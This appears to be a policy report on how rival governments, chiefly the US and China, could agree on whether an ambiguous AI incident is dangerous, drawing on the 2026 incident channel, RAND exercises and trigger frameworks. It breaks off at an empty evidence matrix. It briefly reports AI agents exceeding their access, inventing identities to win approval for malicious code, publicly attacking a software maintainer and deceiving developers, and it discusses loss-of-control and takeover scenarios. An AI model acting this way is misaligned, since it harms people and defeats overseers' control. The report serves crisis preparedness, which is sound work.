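# How rival states can agree on whether an ambiguous AI event is dangerous

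## Ambiguous AI events and what a joint diagnosis is

An ambiguous AI event is something an AI system did, or may have done, for which the available evidence fits both a harmless and a dangerous explanation. It becomes an international problem when it involves two countries whose governments distrust each other. Each government will judge the event separately and may act before the other has finished.

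Take an invented case. Early one Monday, banks in two rival countries find an intruder in their payment systems. It tries thousands of passwords and software flaws an hour, changes its method within seconds of each block, and leaves the same traces in both countries. The speed suggests that an AI system is doing the work. No money has gone missing. Each government has four candidate explanations:

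- A software fault. Some company's AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), perhaps one that tests bank security, has strayed beyond the machines its owner assigned to it.
- Criminals are using an AI system to prepare a theft.
- The rival state is using an AI system to prepare an attack.
- An AI system is acting against its operators, and no person is directing it.

The right response depends on which explanation is true. If the cause is a software fault, the owner switches the agent off and apologises. If criminals are responsible, the two police forces should exchange server logs. But if the rival state is the intruder, sharing those logs would show it what the defenders can see, so a prudent government would withhold them and put its cyber forces on alert. If an AI system is acting on its own, both countries may have to shut down machines within the same hour, since a copy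 that survives in one country can return to the other. A wrong diagnosis can itself be dangerous. Tsinghua CISS, the international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned that where major powers already distrust each other, cyber incidents involving AI "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation".

In this report, a *reading* is one party's judgement of what an event is and how dangerous it is. A *joint diagnosis* is the process in which two or more states reach the same reading of an event or identify exactly where their readings differ. Identifying the difference counts as a result because officials can then look for the log or test that would settle the disagreement. The bank case is invented, but investigators faced some of the same questions in July 2026, after an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

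### Detection, notification, attribution and diagnosis

Officials and journalists often run four different tasks together when they talk about handling an AI incident.

*Detection* is noticing that something unusual has happened, before anyone knows what it means. In the bank case, a night-shift engineer sees logins from machines that should be idle. *Notification* is telling another state that an event has happened. One finance ministry calls the other to report an intrusion at three banks, which it can do within minutes and without a theory of the cause.

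*Attribution* is deciding who or what caused the event. Investigators might trace the traffic to rented servers, then to the account that paid for them, then to the AI model that was running on those servers. *Diagnosis* also covers the danger: what is happening, how bad it could get, and whether it is still going on.

Attribution and diagnosis are easy to confuse, but investigators can reach either one without the other. Suppose they establish that the intruder is a security company's own testing agent. They still do not know whether the agent has copied itself to other machines or whether its owner can stop it. Now suppose instead that nobody can trace the traffic, but engineers find that the intruder has reached the system that settles payments between banks. They know the event is dangerous without knowing what caused it. A government that insists on attribution first would lose hours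 it needs for containment.

Each government also knows, or can find out, whether its own intelligence services are behind the intrusion, but it cannot be sure about the other's. If a government is not responsible, it can rule itself out, while its rival must still consider the possibility. Calling the rival to deny involvement helps only to the extent that the rival trusts the denial.

### Loss of control and why the term is disputed

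The explanation in which a system acts against its operators involves the most contested term in the subject, *loss of control*. It means that an AI system is acting outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. This definition follows the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by about a hundred experts, backed by some thirty countries.

The phrase "no clear way" is hard to apply because people usually learn whether they can regain control only by trying. For example, bank staff might disconnect a hundred infected machines and then find the intruder on another. After an hour, that pattern would fit a runaway AI system and a persistent human hacker with good tools equally well.

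Many people also use "loss of control" for much smaller things. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) listed two incidents that had raised concern about AI acting without human oversight: an OpenAI agent got unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and an Anthropic model invented identities to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The operators seem to have still been able to switch those systems off. If so, neither incident meets the International AI Safety Report's definition, though a newspaper might well call both loss of control.

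*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests AI systems for deception, grades events by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. In a *deviation*, the mildest band, a system does something its operators did not intend, and the harm is limited. In *bounded loss of control*, the harm is serious, but people can still contain it, though perhaps with great difficulty. In *strict loss of control*, nobody can contain it. The scale suits a crisis better than a yes-or-no definition because officials can call the bank intrusion a deviation on Monday and move it up a band on Tuesday without contradicting themselves. Rival states can still dispute whether a loss of control is bounded or strict, because that depends on whether anyone can stop the system, and nobody knows that in the first hours.

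Governments have adopted the term anyway. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, names four dangers that recur in the policies of very different states: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control. It calls the last the most debated and the hardest to define. The difficulty is probably also political, because a government that reports a loss of control to its rival admits that one of its own companies has built something it cannot stop.

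### Three kinds of crisis

Ambiguous events matter most when they may be the start of something larger, and the larger thing could take three forms.

In a *fast takeover by an AI system*, the system seizes computers, money, infrastructure or weapons within days or weeks, against the will of the people who run it. Early signs would look like ordinary intrusions, and governments would have very little time to tell the difference.

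In a *gradual loss of human control*, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems in companies, markets and public offices until they can no longer regain the power to make those decisions themselves. No single event marks the change, so there may never be an alarm. Two governments could watch the same trend for years and disagree on whether it is a problem.

In a *conflict between states that use powerful AI*, people stay in charge of their AI systems, and the danger comes from what they do to each other with those systems. One state may mistake an accident for an attack, or the reverse.

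The bank intrusion could be the first hours of a takeover or the opening move of a conflict. It could also be a harmless fault that reveals a gradual loss of control, if the banks discover during the clean-up that their staff can no longer run the payment system without AI. Some make the strong claim that agreeing on a diagnosis is the one need common to all three cases.

### The US-China incident channel

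The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* dates their first intergovernmental meeting on AI to May 2024, in Geneva. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to start talks again during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

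US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. He called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent presented it as a channel for communication rather than a treaty. The US kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen that issue. China had not yet accepted the proposal or described it in public.

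Both governments announced an agreement at the end of Xi's state visit, five days after Bessent's proposal. Their texts nearly match. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral channel "for SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel "for AI incidents".

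"SI" and "AI" probably refer to the same technology. ChinaTechNews explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese government kept the old one. The mismatch could still cause trouble during an incident, because most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. An official who understood the American term that way could conclude that the channel didn't cover an intrusion by an ordinary AI agent.

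ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called China's one-page statement "light on details". The statement did include an agreement between the two militaries, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An AI event with a military side could therefore be handled through either of two communication lines, and the published texts do not assign such events to either one.

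In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

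According to the paraphrase of that speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), either nation could use the channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents "involving its models". If the final rules follow that wording, a government would have to know whose model was involved before it could be sure that the channel applied. In the bank case, neither government knows whose model it is, and that is when a call would help most. The wording also allows governments to send alerts but doesn't require them to.

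Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An incident channel is compatible with both positions, since a line between two capitals is not a global rule. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent described a further agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions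 made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that it did not appear in any written statement found from the talks. The dispute over AI chips and export controls continued, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

As of early December 2026, no public text specifies which events warrant an alert, who staffs the line or what happens after one is sent. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out these gaps two days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the public record of that meeting does not fill them.

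States can borrow from existing drafts when deciding which events count. The opinion piece on the GCSP site suggests a common definition of a critical incident that would cover the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. Including "behaviour outside intended limits" could lead to several hotline calls a week, and officials might stop answering. The same piece proposes a reporting window of about 72 hours, similar to the one in New York's AI law. That is far too slow for two governments when the same intruder is in both countries' banks and adapts in seconds, though it may suit a company reporting to its regulator.

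At the 2024 Geneva talks, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. In 2026 the Treasury led for the United States, and Bessent's counterpart in the September talks was Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also handled trade. Finance officials would be well placed to assess a bank intrusion, but less so to judge whether a model is copying itself.

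The nearest working model for what follows an alert is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety between their ships and aircraft. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body that draws on this agreement. They find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime talks are a form of *deconfliction*, meaning measures that keep two states' actions from colliding or from looking like attacks. Deconfliction is easier at sea than in a computer network, because both navies can usually see the ship. With an AI event, officials from the two countries may have to work out together what is happening, and neither government has published a procedure for that.

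## Deciding whether agreement is needed before acting

A procedure for jointly assessing an event would take months to negotiate and would take up hours in a crisis. It is worth having only if governments need to agree on what is happening before they act.

The argument for requiring rival governments to agree before acting is that every response to a dangerous AI event depends on knowing what the event is. To shut systems down, officials must know which machines to switch off. To monitor them, they must know what to look for. To practise deconfliction, which means keeping the two countries' actions from colliding, they must be able to tell a rival's emergency measure from a hostile move. If the two governments disagree about what is happening, each may undo the other's work or mistake it for an attack. A fast takeover, a gradual loss of control and a conflict between states all call for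 some mix of these responses, so agreement about what is happening would be the one need common to every AI crisis.

Experience with other crises gives the claim some support. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compare the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that cooperation failed in the pandemic because quarrels over origins and blame kept governments from seeing a common threat. In 2008 the problem was clearer and harmed all the major powers. But they study which crises lead to lasting international rules, which is a broader problem than the one a government faces when it needs to stop an intruder immediately.

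The reasoning also has a gap, because it shows that each government needs an answer but not that both need the same one.

### Which tasks need a shared reading

In the case of the intruder in two countries' banks, one government can start a shutdown without the other's agreement by ordering its own banks to disconnect infected machines. But if copies are running in both countries, the other government has to act too, and it won't take its payment system offline for a threat it doesn't believe in. The two governments then need to agree that something is spreading and that disconnecting machines will slow it, but they don't need to agree on who started it.

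Monitoring usually requires less agreement. Engineers in each country can search their own networks once they have a technical description of the traces to look for, and one side can send that description without taking a view on the danger. But when monitoring checks a promise, such as a rival's promise not to train a certain kind of system, the two governments must agree on what would break it.

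Deconfliction requires each government to know how the other interprets the event, but not to agree with it. Suppose one government blames criminals, while the other fears a runaway AI system and overnight closes three data centres and cuts a cable link. The first government will probably see this as an overreaction if the second has explained its reasons, but otherwise may mistake it for preparations for an attack. Finding out exactly where their interpretations differ is enough to prevent that mistake, and already counts as a joint diagnosis.

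Governments can also strengthen their own defences, a task that the original argument leaves out and that requires nobody else's opinion.

| Task | Fast takeover by an AI system | Gradual loss of human control | Conflict between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting systems down | Shared reading if copies can cross the border; otherwise one state's | Shared reading if a state that cuts back alone would lose ground | One state's reading, for its own systems |
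| Monitoring | One state's reading, plus a description of the traces | Shared measures, so that figures are comparable | One state's reading for spying; shared for checking a promise |
| Deconfliction | Each must know the other's reading | Seldom needed | Each must know the other's reading |
| Strengthening one's own defences | One state's reading | One state's reading | One state's reading |

An official could dispute several of these entries, but the two states need to interpret the event the same way in only four of the twelve cells, and in most of those only under certain conditions. In two more, each side has to know what the other thinks. The claim that rival states must agree before acting is therefore too strong, though it holds for the case that frightens people most, an AI system spreading through both countries at once.

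### What officials did in RAND's exercises

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have come closest to testing how much a diagnosis matters. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 players, 11 to 14 per run, were 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts. They played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security.

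The first turn opened with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, but the players did not learn who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later in game time, they received confirmation that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals were unknown, had spread through systems worldwide and were taking control of factories.

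In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

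The players saw these options as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it to help hunt down a rogue AI. They also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses, so an event can raise tension between two states before either has accused the other.

They also looked for "no-regret" responses, which made sense whoever the culprit was. These were to strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government can therefore do a good deal in the first hours without a diagnosis, but it needs one to choose between confronting its rival and asking it for help.

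The exercise is good evidence that one government needs an assessment of the event, but weak evidence that two governments need the same one, because RAND had people play only the American side. No player could refuse Washington's call, blame the attack on the CIA or announce a different verdict. Between turns, the designers also settled who was responsible, while a real committee might still be arguing about it. In all four runs, the American players called cooperation with China vital against a rogue AI and wanted a back channel for it set up beforehand. A Chinese committee with different evidence might have wanted something else, which a run with a second room of players could test. Girven, who described the wider series of 52 runs across nine scenarios, said its goal was preparedness rather than prediction.

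The following year, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the cabinet's own government had backed and funded. The officials knew who was misusing which model, but they still spent time debating what they were facing, because nobody had settled in advance when a wave of such attacks becomes a national crisis.

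The European officials also struggled to reach an honest judgment of their own. They had no independent way to assess the model and depended on what its developer chose to share. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Two rival governments, each with its own national champion, would face similar pressure in opposite directions. The officials also found international negotiations too slow for the crisis, which counts against any plan that requires agreement before action.

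### Acting alone

The simplest alternative to agreement is for whoever controls the system to stop it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign without having to persuade the Chinese government of anything first.

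This works as long as somebody identifiable can shut the system down. In another incident that Gomez and colleagues examined, a software maintainer rejected an AI coding agent's code, and the agent then researched the maintainer and attacked them in public. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. In the second turn of the European exercises, a competitor released a model as capable as FlowGPT with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The officials lost the leverage they'd had over the first developer.

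States might also act alone against each other. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this in 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It concerns superintelligence in the researchers' sense. A state that alone possessed such a system could overpower every other, so states would spy on their rivals' AI projects and sabotage any that looked like an imminent threat to their survival. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, attack a data centre. Since every state would expect this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance.

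Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the plan against its critics. They argue that a state acts when it perceives a threat, whether or not the other side agrees, and that the prospect of sabotage deters even if the victim could never prove who did it. They name one activity that would clearly justify disruption: a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement. But they think vague red lines can deter too. For example, nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

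If they are right, rivals can keep each other in check without a shared reading. But each state then depends on its own reading being correct. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes the two possible errors. In a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The US sabotages the project, and China may retaliate. In a missed alarm, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior US officials said that it had surprised them. Much of the advance came from better algorithms, which an observer counting chips and data centres would not see.

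*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also objects that the red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where deterrence had clearer lines and better visibility. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes an earlier RAND critique, which warned that each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

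Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is a fair point about blame, but their remedy is ongoing dialogue about how each state would respond to specific developments, along with inspections and other verification. Governments that do this are already building much of a shared interpretation of AI events in peacetime. As a last resort, Hendrycks and Khoja would let early acts of sabotage signal that a rival has crossed a line. But such sabotage is itself an ambiguous AI event. When a training run fails, engineers may suspect a bug, a disgruntled colleague or a foreign spy service, and if they conclude it was a bug, they won't know they were warned.

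Other work suggests that shared understanding would not be enough to stop the sabotage. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China, at first as a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented numbers, each state gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other state does, a state gets one point more by sabotaging (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Both therefore sabotage and get 2, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

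The players in this game agree on the facts, including the options and the payoffs, but they still harm each other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the RAND model makes competition fiercer. Two governments that agree on what an AI event is may therefore still respond in ways that hurt both, and a diagnosis helps only where disagreement about the facts was part of the problem. In the bank case, that disagreement probably would be part of the problem, since neither government gains from a runaway program in its payment system.

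### Reassuring a rival without agreeing on the event

A government can also offer assurances about its own conduct without settling whether the event is dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could show its adversaries that it would not threaten their existence, even if it gained AI systems that would let it overpower them. The aim is to reduce the chance of a *preventive war*, which a state starts now because it fears being too weak later. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that Washington use new AI capabilities with visible restraint.

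The same idea could work on a smaller scale during an incident. In the bank case, one government could tell the other that it will disconnect its clearing banks at three in the morning, that its cyber forces have orders only to defend, and that it will take no action abroad for the next 24 hours. It can say all this without first explaining the intrusion. It also knows its own plans, whereas anything it says about the intruder is partly guesswork.

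Reassurance is best suited to a conflict between states and does much less to address an AI takeover. Two governments could convince each other of their peaceful intentions while an AI system kept copying itself, and a state that has lost control of a system can't promise what that system will do. Promises also have to be believable, and Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Other parts of the same plan come closer to helping states identify what is happening. They include better detection of loss of control, an ability to attribute attacks, and coordination on dangers that both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

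Mazarr's plan centres on resilience, the ability to absorb an attack or accident and keep working. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry harder to disable. A bank with offline backups can recover from an intrusion no matter who caused it. Resilience also allows more time for diagnosis, because a government that could survive a missed alarm can wait for better evidence, so its action threshold is higher. But a government may have to explain its defences. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see some ways of protecting AI projects against sabotage as a serious escalation.

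### Triggers fixed in advance

Governments could instead agree before a crisis, while conditions are calm, that a certain kind of event will trigger a certain response. Officials would then have little left to judge when such an event occurs.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that parties who can't agree on how likely a danger is can still tell each other what they would do if it appeared. It proposes a registry of planned responses. An independent panel writes scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. A public authority then compares the plans and looks for gaps. Rival governments have no common authority to do this, but they could exchange a few such plans directly.

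Mengesha also cites experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avert a climate catastrophe. When they don't know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapses, even among players who understand the stakes and want to cooperate. An agreed trigger would give two governments a common point at which to act, though nobody can promise that the danger begins there.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes the boldest case for automatic action, arguing that emergency measures should work even when detection and verification work badly. For accidental losses of control, the main tool would be a circuit-breaker that cuts off systems automatically, as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall. For an AI system that works against its operators, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of escalating measures, because an adversary adapts. Officials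 must still decide whether the event is an accident in order to choose between these responses. They also need a diagnosis before they lift containment, because Gruetzemacher warns that lifting it before the threat is eliminated puts them back where they began. A circuit-breaker can disconnect the banks before anyone knows what the intruder is, but someone has to know before reconnecting them. If the two countries' banks are linked, both governments have to be satisfied first.

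### A test of triggers on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether triggers of this sort would catch real incidents. They built a framework of eight criteria, which assessors apply in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does existing law put it out of scope, for example because it is military?
3. Does it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, assessors escalate at once.
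4. Does it have the same root cause as earlier incidents? If so, assessors treat them as one.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and has the harm reached the fourth of five levels, "severe"?
6. Does containing it require more than one country?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Assessors can *escalate* an incident that requires international coordination, issue an *alert* when sharing information or lending expertise is enough, or *discard* the incident. The team tried the framework on ten incidents, then changed details of each to see when the result would change.

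| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used an AI agent for espionage | Escalated | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual deepfakes without consent | Escalated | Severe when counted together |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalated | Severe when counted together |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-made fake news | Escalated | A pattern with lasting harm across borders |
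| Linked websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalated | A pattern with lasting harm across borders |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged terrorists in India plotted to use the poison ricin | Discarded | No confirmation that AI was involved |
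| An army used AI to choose targets | Discarded | Military, so out of scope |
| An AI company allegedly failed to report a future school shooter | Discarded | AI did not help cause the harm |

The team considered 27 possible criteria before settling on these, and it left out the intent of whoever was responsible. Assessors can rarely establish intent early on, and the decision to escalate doesn't depend on it. World Health Organization rules likewise apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Both examples suggest that rivals can coordinate without first agreeing on a culprit.

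The framework still requires some diagnosis, though. Its first question is whether AI was involved, which excluded the ricin plot. In the bank case, investigators infer an AI system only from the intruder's speed, so a cautious assessor might discard the incident within the hour. "Loss of developer control" is supposed to trigger immediate escalation, but people can dispute for days whether it has happened. Two of the five escalations, for the deepfakes and the psychological harm, also rested on judgement, because neither incident reached level four in any single category by the severity scale's written descriptions. A rule that excludes military systems would also miss some of the events most likely to start a conflict between states.

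Ten incidents are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might classify some of them differently. The sample consisted mostly of events already in a database of AI incidents, so it provides some evidence about missed alarms but very little about false ones. To learn how often the framework would lead diplomats to call each other over a harmless software fault, someone would have to test it on a few hundred such faults.

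### Why rules that wait for harm miss early dangers

Gomez and colleagues compared their framework with the reporting triggers in two existing laws, as the rules stood in April 2026. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". On the team's reading, all four categories of serious incident require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, covers the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death, injury or property damage. It also sets very high numerical thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

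Rules that require reports only after harm is confirmed miss early dangers because the people who see the cause seldom see the harm. A developer may discover that thieves have copied its model, but it cannot see what they do with the copy. Months later, a hospital in another country may suffer an attack without knowing that anyone stole a model. Under such a rule, the developer may report too late to stop the thieves, or never. In the bank case, nobody is hurt and no money is missing, so the rule would probably produce no alert.

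Gomez and colleagues propose escalating before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. Public health has a precedent in the rule that governments must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. The team found only one clause in SB 53 that currently works this way, which covers AI systems that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls.

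Whoever writes a trigger also has to ask who would observe the condition. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered some state influence campaigns that left no sign in any developer's systems. Developers see most of the early warnings of other incidents but have the least reason to report them.

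Triggers also depend on common definitions, and few exist. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of two incidents with autonomous AI agents, points out that a framework one organisation writes for itself is not a standard for everyone the incident affects. It calls for a common definition of a reportable incident and a preserved record of the evidence. Rivals who use triggers still have to agree on definitions, but they can do so in peacetime, which should be easier than agreeing on a live event.

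How much a trigger should set off automatically depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Two governments could safely automate a phone call, the preservation of logs and a brief disconnection, because a false alarm would do them little harm. An automatic military response would give no one the chance to question the warning, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a satellite system reported American missiles. In the framework of Gomez and colleagues, escalation means that countries begin to coordinate, so the best use of a trigger may be to start a joint diagnosis early.

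### Gradual loss of control

A gradual loss of human control is the hardest case for the claim, because there may be no event to agree about. For example, a bank might let an AI system approve small payments, then large ones, and then stop training staff to approve them, and each step may be sensible on its own.

Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem with *standing conditions*, their term for harms that continue at a low level across a large population without a clear beginning or end. One example is psychological harm to chatbot users. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment, roughly the danger that people give up their own judgement to the model, in fewer than one in a thousand.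 That rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Harm like this crosses borders every day, so a trigger based on cross-border harm would be met constantly and officials would learn to ignore it, while a trigger that requires a distinct event would never be met.

One proposal is to watch for abnormal change. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud and step in when losses exceed a set tolerance. Governments and companies could likewise agree on categories of AI harm, monitor them continuously, and decide how large an increase would count as an incident. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet measure the same thing, so nobody can simply add up their figures.

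A useful measure of human control might be the share of a country's payment traffic that bank staff could handle for a week without AI. Two governments could agree on how to measure that share and how low it may fall. But a limit on sudden changes would miss a steady decline in which each month looks much like the last. A fixed minimum would catch the decline, though someone would have to choose it with little evidence of where the danger begins. Monitoring this share also wouldn't really be diagnosing an event.

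Agreement might change little. Two governments could both conclude that their people are losing control, and each could still refuse to slow down for fear that the other would pull ahead. They would then be like the two states in the sabotage game, which agree on everything and end up worse off. But a government willing to pay for these measures can train bank clerks and keep manual backups whatever its rival believes.

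Gruetzemacher groups gradual disempowerment with accidental losses of control, for which circuit-breakers are the recommended response. Circuit-breakers suit gradual disempowerment poorly because they need a condition to trip them, and a slow trend may never produce one. Tripping one late could also cause the damage it was meant to prevent. If a bank's staff can no longer process payments themselves, for example, the bank stops paying people when the AI is switched off.

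Mazarr sees gradual change mostly as good news, because if superintelligence arrives through many uneven steps, no single moment comes at which a state must attack or lose everything. But without such a moment, governments also have less reason to agree. Mazarr still expects smaller, discrete incidents along the way, some from misuse and some from loss of control. These incidents would give two governments something definite to diagnose.

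## Listing the possible explanations and weighing them

Officials first have to break the question of whether an event is dangerous into competing explanations that would each leave different evidence, because they can't answer the question directly from a server log.

In the bank case, the list so far has four entries: a software fault, criminals, the rival state, and an AI system acting against its operators. It is probably incomplete. Someone might have hijacked a security company's testing agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads. The company would see its own agent at work and report a fault, unaware that an outsider was steering it. A third country might also be imitating one of the two rivals.

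Some cases belong in two categories. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI about detecting systems that have escaped human control. One specialist expected many incidents to fall between accident and attack, as when a person gives an agent a broad task and the agent carries it out by methods nobody authorised.

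*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives a longer list of possible causes, including poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, planted instructions and a model secretly swapped for another. It also includes the possibility that the model worked as built and did harm without any attack, so that investigators don't assume an enemy was responsible.

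### Comparing explanations with a matrix

Intelligence agencies have a method for this kind of problem, which Heuer (1999) calls *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book written for CIA analysts. Heuer observes that most analysts pick the explanation they think is most likely and check whether the evidence fits it. The evidence usually does fit, but much of it also fits the other explanations.

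Heuer's remedy is a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Analysts take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each explanation. This is how the matrix might look for the bank intrusion, with invented evidence and rough judgements:

| Evidence | Software fault | Criminals | Rival state | AI acting against its operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
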